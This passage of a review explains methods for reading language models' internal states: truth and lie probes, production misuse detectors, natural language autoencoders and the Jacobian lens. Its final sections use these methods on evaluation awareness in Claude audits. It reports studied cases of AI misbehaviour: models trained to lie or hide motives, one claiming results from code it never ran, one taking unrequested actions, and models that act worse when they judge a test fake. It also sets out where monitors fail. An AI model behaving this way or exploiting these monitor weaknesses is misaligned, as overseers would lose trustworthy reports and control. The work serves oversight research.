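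In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built the readout that comes closest to a written report of what a model represents. They gave Tulu-2-13b, a chat version of Llama 2, short texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food, and tried to recover all six facts from the activations as statements.

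Two linear probes can be run on the text "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru.", one to detect names and the other to detect countries. For each country on its list, the country probe has a direction equal to the average activation for that country minus the average over all countries. At every token, it reports the country whose direction best matches the activation, or nothing if no match is strong enough.

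The probes have now identified Greg, Laura, Italy and Peru, but not who lives where. Earlier work had shown that such an activation is roughly a sum, Z = f + b, in which f encodes the word and b acts as a tag that links it to other words. To find the directions that hold these tags, Feng and colleagues erased the difference between the two people's tags, so that the model could no longer match people to countries. They then calculated which changes to the activations would restore the correct answers, and found that changing 50 of the 5,120 dimensions was enough. When they swapped this part of the activations between two names, the model answered as if the two people had swapped countries, so it uses the tags.

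Finally, the readout matches each attribute to the name with the most similar tag. If the similarity is 3 between "Italy" and "Greg" and −2 between "Italy" and "Laura", it outputs "Greg lives in Italy".

Feng and colleagues built the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They scored the overlap between the decoded and true statements, which is the number of statements in both sets divided by the number in either. If there are six true statements and the readout gets five right and one wrong, it scores 5/7, or 0.71. Guessing which person each attribute belongs to gets three of six right on average, for a score of about 3/9, or 0.33. The readout scored about the same as guessing when they replaced the tag directions with random ones.

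| Text | Asking the model: overlap | Asking the model: all six right | Probes: overlap | Probes: all six right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | 97% |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 93% | 0.90 | 55% |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 | 26% |
| Short stories after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 4% | 0.90 | 55% |
| Spanish translations, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0.00 | 0% | 0.68 | 9% |

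In the tests in the last two rows, the researchers corrupted the model's answers, and the probes matched the text much more closely than the answers did. This is not very surprising in the first test, because a model needs the right answer to give the opposite one.

A third test used texts that contradict gender stereotypes, for instance by making the nurse male and the CEO female. Both the model's answers and the probes were less accurate on these texts than on stereotypical ones, but the probes were less biased. The bias had apparently already affected how the model linked people to genders. This kind of error is encouraging for monitoring because the probes seem to reveal a mistake that Liu's readout of the football's location would have hidden.

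The method covers only three kinds of fact, with a fixed list of values for each, and the tags became hard to tell apart when a text described three people. On ordinary stories, the model got all six facts right 93% of the time and the probes 55%, so an overseer who flagged every disagreement between them would raise false alarms on at least 38% of these stories.

### Models trained to err on cue

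Feng and colleagues could check their probes against the text, but overseers would most like a readout to answer questions they can't check themselves. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, imitated this situation by training models to give right answers when the prompt mentioned Alice and systematically wrong ones when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "34 + 25 = 69" true. They trained 96 such models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

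They then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts only and applied them to Bob's. The model answers Alice's prompts correctly, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either the right answer or the model's answer, and only Bob's prompts show which it has learned.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The best method recovered 89% of the gap between matching Bob's errors and matching the truth. When the probes were trained on easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the best method scored 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the right answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores.

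Probes on the middle layers gave the best results. In later layers, probes sometimes followed whatever the model was about to output, which made them useless as a check on that output. The design also favours the probes, because they can only recover a right answer that the model has learned, and the training that taught each model Bob's errors also taught it the right answers for Alice.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of wrong answers. It learns the usual pattern of probe scores across layers on Alice's easy questions and flags prompts that deviate from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector may be responding partly to the name alone, since its AUROC was still about 0.7 to 0.9 on three sets of questions where Bob's answers hardly differed from Alice's.

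### What a truth probe detects

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something that only correlates with truth in its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this with negation. They trained probes on LLaMA-30B's activations for statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", using a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject that was not in their training data. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%. Adding the original scientific facts, along with negated statements about companies, to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

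Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that needs no labels. It looks for a direction that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, as probabilities of truth should. The resulting probes were right 50% to 57% of the time, and most had only learned to detect the negation. They point out that many properties besides truth meet this condition, since the probability that a statement is commonly believed and the probability that it isn't also add up to one.

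The negation problem now seems to depend partly on which layer is probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain facts classified negated ones almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10 but classified them well in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found a consistent truth direction in some models but not others, depending largely on how capable the model was. Transfer between tasks seems harder to fix. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared seven datasets and found that probes trained to recognise right answers in one task failed in others.

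Even an accurate probe needn't reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't his opinions, and he doesn't act on them. Similarly, a correct answer that a probe can decode isn't the model's belief if the model never uses it. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) also question whether a disagreement between a probe and a model's output shows that the model is lying.

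Levinstein and Herrmann criticize the probes, but they don't conclude that language models lack beliefs, since tracking the truth could help a system predict text.

### Lies in character and lies from training

Many recent detectors try to flag statements that a model outputs but represents as false. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested earlier probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks film-makers staged the moon landing. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives as an ordinary assistant. This use of "lie" is debatable, but the user receives the same false information whether or not the model is playing a character.

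On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes distinguished the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came with an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers placed both answers after the same instruction, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33.

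A further test suggested that some probes had learned to detect whether the model was following instructions instead of whether it was being honest, two things that usually go together. In one example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers supplied two answers: "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On pairs like this, nearly every earlier probe rated the wrong answer as more truthful.

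Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that break this link, and it scored 0.98 on the characters. It also scored perfectly on tests for the false cues they had identified, though they had designed its training for that purpose. Other false cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all of those tests but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character instruction.

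A model that learned to lie in training may be harder to catch than one that is told to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared the two at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained 13 models to conceal something. One assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but denies having any information about her gender when asked.

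Three detectors based on activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models told to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. A language model that read the written reasoning of the models trained to lie scored 0.82, but this comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

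Cooney and colleagues also corrected a widely cited result. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. After fixing how the released code set the alarm threshold, Cooney and colleagues got 73.2%.

They think lie detectors could plausibly be one useful tool among several in an audit, but that using them to support confident claims about what a model believes is far out of reach. It is encouraging that, across 31 open models told to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models.

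### One correct flag in 106

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 agent transcript in 10,000 is bad, and that a detector flags 95% of bad transcripts and 1% of harmless ones. In a million transcripts, it would flag 95 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its flags would be false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
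|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or about 1 in 106. The flags are still useful for triage, because reviewers could find 95 of the 100 bad transcripts by reading about 1% of the total. But a company that shut down an agent at every flag would stop about 105 harmless runs for each bad one, and a single flag would not be good evidence that a model had lied.

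For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Confirming a rate that low would take tens of thousands of harmless transcripts, far more than the roughly 5,000 examples in Cooney and colleagues' main test of models told to lie. Adding a second check with the same error rates would also make nearly half of the flags correct, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. Two probes that read the same activations may well make the same mistakes.

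Long transcripts make the problem worse. If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step of an agent's work, and the errors are independent, it will flag 63% of harmless 100-step transcripts at least once.

The assumed detection rate of 95% may also be far too high for the cases that matter most. On the models trained to lie, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52. If its false-alarm rate was 1%, it caught only about 5% of the lies. At that detection rate, about 1 flag in 2,000 would be correct, and the probe would miss 95 of the 100 bad transcripts. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, so a lower threshold would catch more lies but also raise more false alarms.

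### Probes in deployed products

AI companies already use activation probes, mainly to detect dangerous requests from users. Google DeepMind uses them in Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared many probe designs, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are rare.

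| Test data | Error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarm | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests | Miss | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests inside very long texts | Miss | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Miss | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
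| Attack requests disguised as stories | Miss | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its score over all the tokens, so a short request barely affects the score of a text several hundred thousand tokens long. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This difference matters for monitoring agents, because a long transcript can contain only a few harmful steps.

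A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything.

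Anthropic uses a similar arrangement, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them. In a trial on real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 5 in 10,000. If 1 in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct.

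In November 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* still named accuracy, localisation and computing overhead as obstacles to wider use of probes. Its detector replaces the usual linear readout with a small network, trained on long records of agents at work, that reads the activations in sequence.

### What a useful monitor needs

These deployed probes are meant to detect a kind of request, which experts can label by reading the text. A monitor that checks an agent's situation model, such as whether the agent represents a database as real, has to meet harder conditions.

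- Developers need labels for the state in question, meaning examples in which they know what the model represents as well as what is true. For lies this is partly circular. Cooney and colleagues note that showing that a model believes the opposite of its answer is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases whose lies are detectable somehow.
- The readout has to cover the states that matter, wherever they occur in a transcript. Feng and colleagues' probes can report that Greg lives in Italy, but they have no category for "this is only a test".
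- Its error rates have to hold in situations unlike its training data. Developers can check this in part by separating the state from whatever usually accompanies it, as the test with brackets did, but they can only do so for cues they have thought of.
- The state has to be linked to what the agent does. Because of the belief-action gap, an accurate reading of the state may still be a poor forecast of the next action, so developers should measure how often bad actions follow each reading.

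Training a model against a readout may also make that readout uninformative. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) recommends using its readout alongside other checks in an audit.

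## Evidence from audits of frontier models

Before developers release a model, they put it in invented situations, such as one where it could blackmail somebody, and use its behaviour to predict what it will do in real ones. The prediction can fail if the model behaves well only because it represents the situation as a test, so developers would like to be able to read from its activations whether it does.

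Evaluation awareness is a model's representation that it is being tested, whether or not the model mentions it. "This is a test" is a statement about the model's environment, much as "D4 is black" is a statement about an Othello board. The text usually contains neither statement, so the model has to infer it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned being tested so often in scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime that Anthropic chose not to report the full results. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation in the model's system card, the document on testing that Anthropic publishes when it releases a model. Anthropic presumed that the model was highly aware of being tested even when it didn't say so. In 2026, the company published two readouts that can be used to look for unstated awareness.

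### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A probe can detect only facts that researchers have chosen in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced a way to read activations without such a list. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives one layer's activations at a single token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor then tries to rebuild the activations from those paragraphs alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must have carried most of the information in the activations.

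Let h be the original activations, z the verbalizer's text and AR(z) the reconstruction. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The quality measure, like R², is the share of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where L is the reconstructor's error and h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The NLAs in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

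The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. A fresh copy has never received a middle layer's activations as input, so it writes nonsense about them. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text, focusing on what a language model would need to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activations at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor to produce those activations from the summary. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for texts that let the reconstructor rebuild the activations more accurately.

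The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. But a good score doesn't show that any particular sentence is true. Even a good score also leaves 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained, and a fact as brief as "this is a test" could be in that part.

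### A reply in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA explanations referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In the five such transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the explanations kept mentioning the language the model would later use and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

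According to the explanations, the model represented the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

This is unusually good evidence for a readout, because it led to a checkable prediction about something outside the network. The readout also revealed a mistake the model had made about its user based on spurious cues.

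NLA explanations also include made-up details. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. False claims were common, and longer training did not make them rarer. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking individual claims.

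The researchers could catch these errors by rereading the text, but they have no text against which to check an explanation that indicates the model suspects a test.

The researchers therefore use NLAs mostly to form hypotheses, which they then check in other ways. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer, rather than planned a deception. Deception appeared in the explanations only at the token where the model gave that answer. Using a separate method that traces how parts of the network influence each other, the researchers also found that the model's earlier answer had outweighed the tool's.

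### Unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

In one of Anthropic's blackmail tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But one NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To estimate how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. Another language model judged whether each explanation referred to a test. If at least one did, the researchers counted the model as aware of the test in that transcript.

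They applied this to seven tests of alignment, nine tests of capabilities and several samples of real use. In a sample of Anthropic's work with Claude Code, 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% for 10 of the 16 tests, and in seven of those ten, the model did not mention being tested in any transcript. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, the explanations sometimes included the benchmark's name.

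The comparison is imprecise because the rate for Claude Code comes from only 50 transcripts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test with a rate just above 5% is not clearly different. The scoring rule also magnifies small errors, because a transcript counts as aware if the judge flags even one of its 50 explanations. If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, with each error independent of the others, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. Two of the researchers checked 186 explanations and agreed with the judge on 97% of them, but that sample is far too small to measure an error rate of one in a thousand.

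The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model had openly stated. The small sample, 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long, is only part of the reason, because even explanations for tokens right next to the model's statement didn't mention a test. The researchers recommend using the rates to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

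NLAs are also hard to use on agents because they require so much computation. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every token it explains, and the researchers found it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. Auditors therefore have to sample tokens from a long agent run and can easily miss a brief but important state.

### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published another readout, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It calculates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text, and doesn't use a second model to write explanations.

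Suppose someone slightly changes the activations h at layer ℓ and token t. This changes the final layer's activations at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, in which each entry gives the change in one final activation per unit of change in one earlier activation. The lens averages these tables over many pairs of tokens in a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where t′ is t or any later token

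It then passes the result through the model's own last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm rescales the activations, W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In effect, each token has a direction in the layer's activations. If a layer had only two activations, the direction for "fake" might be (0.5, 1) and the direction for "lunch" (1, −1). Without rescaling, activations of (0.2, 1.5) would score 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6 for "fake" and 0.2 − 1.5 = −1.3 for "lunch", so "fake" would rank higher.

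The averaging matters because activations can affect the next word for reasons peculiar to one text. The average keeps the words that such activations tend to produce across many texts, even if the model never outputs them in the text being examined.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. On other inputs, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or recognised suspicious search results as an attempt to give it hidden instructions. The readouts were mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they showed the word the model was about to write.

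During alignment tests, the lens sometimes showed the words "fake" and "fictional". Removing the corresponding directions from the activations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. This is the audit result most like editing a square in Othello-GPT, since it suggests that the model's good behaviour depended partly on representing the situation as a test. When experiments steered models away from evaluation awareness by other means, misaligned behaviour became more common in Sonnet 4.5 but hardly changed in another Claude model.

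The edit is also harder to interpret than one in Othello, because no rule determines what Claude should do once it stops representing a scenario as fake. The removed directions might also have encoded something else that restrained the model, such as general wariness about the request.

The lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, although its developers describe extensions for longer phrases. This seriously limits its use for reading a situation model. For example, "fake" could refer to an email, a payment or the entire scenario. Feng and colleagues needed tags to work out which person lived in which country, and a ranked list of words doesn't show such links. The lens is also built to find what a model is disposed to put into words, so it may miss a state that affects the model's actions without making any particular word more likely.

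### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic now includes evidence from activations in its system cards. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", and that evaluation awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly. So the model seems to represent real and simulated situations differently, although the Othello results had suggested that an agent might represent them alike. But tests also differ from real use in wording and layout, so some of the separation might be recoverable from word associations alone, as with the maps.

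Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a more detailed search. Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator an NLA and a set of transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. The investigator looked for places where the explanations differed from what the model had written or went beyond it. People then reviewed the resulting groups of cases. They included the following:

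- The model represented a scenario as a fake one that tested whether it would refuse a request, and complied anyway.
- It took a consequential action that the user had not asked for, while representing the user as having approved it.
- It reasoned at length about whether to do something harmful, although the readout suggested that it had already decided.

The false approval is probably the most useful of these for monitoring, because it is a specific error about the agent's situation.

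One of the card's detailed examples is a simulated conversation in which a user becomes heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model handled this well and kept directing the user to friends and a therapist. Nobody mentioned grading, but an explanation included the phrase "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". In another example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version had won decisively in its runs, although the model had no tool for running code. An explanation at that point included the words "never actually ran it in the session".

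The second example is easier to trust because the transcript shows that no run took place. The first has no such confirmation, although much later the model's written reasoning included a brief passage about whether the scenario was a role-play. Anthropic concluded that none of these patterns indicated significant misalignment. The examples can't be used to estimate how common the patterns are, because the transcripts were already suspicious and the investigator was looking for discrepancies.

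Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card does give rates, which cheema discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts link the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

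Cheema's main complaint, which seems justified, is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% would include both cases where the model behaves better because it suspects a test and cases where it behaves worse because it thinks nothing is at stake, and these have opposite implications for how far to trust the audit. A judge's opinion that a readout is connected to a choice is also weaker evidence than an edit that changes the choice. Because the transcripts all come from an audit, the figure doesn't show how often the same method would find "awareness" in real use.

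A small outside experiment suggests that the effect on behaviour may now be large in some settings. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative, and it covers one artificial task without looking at activations. The experiment only tested the effect of telling the model it was in a test. Combining it with a readout could help to show whether the model enters the same state without being told.

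An agent can also mistake a real situation for a test, which could do more damage. The Mythos 5.1 audit measured how often models took seriously harmful actions after concluding that their situation wasn't real. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did this significantly less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic also warns that a model may convince itself that its surroundings are simulated because that conclusion is convenient. An overseer would therefore have reason to intervene if a reading showed that the model represented real work as fake, even if it had behaved well until then.

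Evidence about other developers' models mostly concerns evaluation awareness that appears in the models' text. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found more of it in Meta's Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before. Muse Spark's reasoning mentioned Apollo by name. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes a small training run in which evaluation awareness became more common even though every example of it had been removed from the data. The speaker expects the same for anyone who trains modern models with reinforcement learning. If so, other developers need readouts of unstated awareness as much as Anthropic does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and NLAs for several open models, so outsiders can at least test the method on those.

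### Checking a readout against an unknown belief

Researchers studying Othello models know the true board, whereas developers auditing a model know that the scenario is a test but not whether the model represents it as one. A readout that always returned "test" would be correct for every scenario in the audit without providing any information about the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed factors that should make the model more or less confident that it was being tested, and checked whether the readout moved as expected. It did, even in transcripts where the model almost never mentioned a test. But each change could have moved the readout for reasons other than a change in that confidence.

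| What differed | Effect on awareness measured by the NLA | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | Above 5% in 10 of 16 tests, 4% in Claude Code | Tests have distinctive topics and formats |
| Adding or subtracting a direction for "being tested" | Rose when added and fell when subtracted, in all six tests | The verbalizer may simply describe the added direction |
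| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | Equal or lower in all 11 tests, though several differences were within the noise | Rewriting also removes the look of an exam |

One test question listed some chemical measurements and four lettered answers. In the realistic rewrite, a chemist asks for help identifying a compound they have just made. The activations for the original question might encode only "multiple-choice chemistry question". The verbalizer began as a copy of Claude, which has learned a lot about AI benchmarks, so it could add on its own that the question comes from a benchmark. The inference would then happen in the readout, as with Liu's readout of the football's location.

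Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer more than the activations encode. They suggest that it has less opportunity to do so than a model asked directly whether it is in a test, because the verbalizer receives the activations at one token instead of the whole text. A model asked directly could also answer dishonestly. These are reasonable arguments for preferring NLAs to direct questions, but they don't show how much of an explanation comes from the activations.

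Editing an explanation is a stricter test. In one experiment, Opus 4.6's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA explanation for the token at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change to the activations had less effect.

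As in the Othello experiments, the researchers edited one fact about the situation and the output changed in the direction the new fact implied. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making the words of the answer more likely. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce it through the public version of the model.

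Another approach is to audit a model that researchers have deliberately given a hidden motive. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score models during training. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor using an NLA could discover this motive without access to the training data, whereas auditors using earlier tools could not do so reliably. The NLA's own training data did not include the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the model trained on them.

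Success depended on which layer the NLAs were trained on. NLAs trained just before the middle of the network produced explanations that mentioned the biased scoring systems, while those trained two thirds of the way through produced explanations that mentioned the individual habits but not the motive connecting them. The researchers had chosen the earlier layer because previous work on the same model had found the relevant representation there. Someone auditing a new model for an unknown motive would not have such work to guide the choice of layer.
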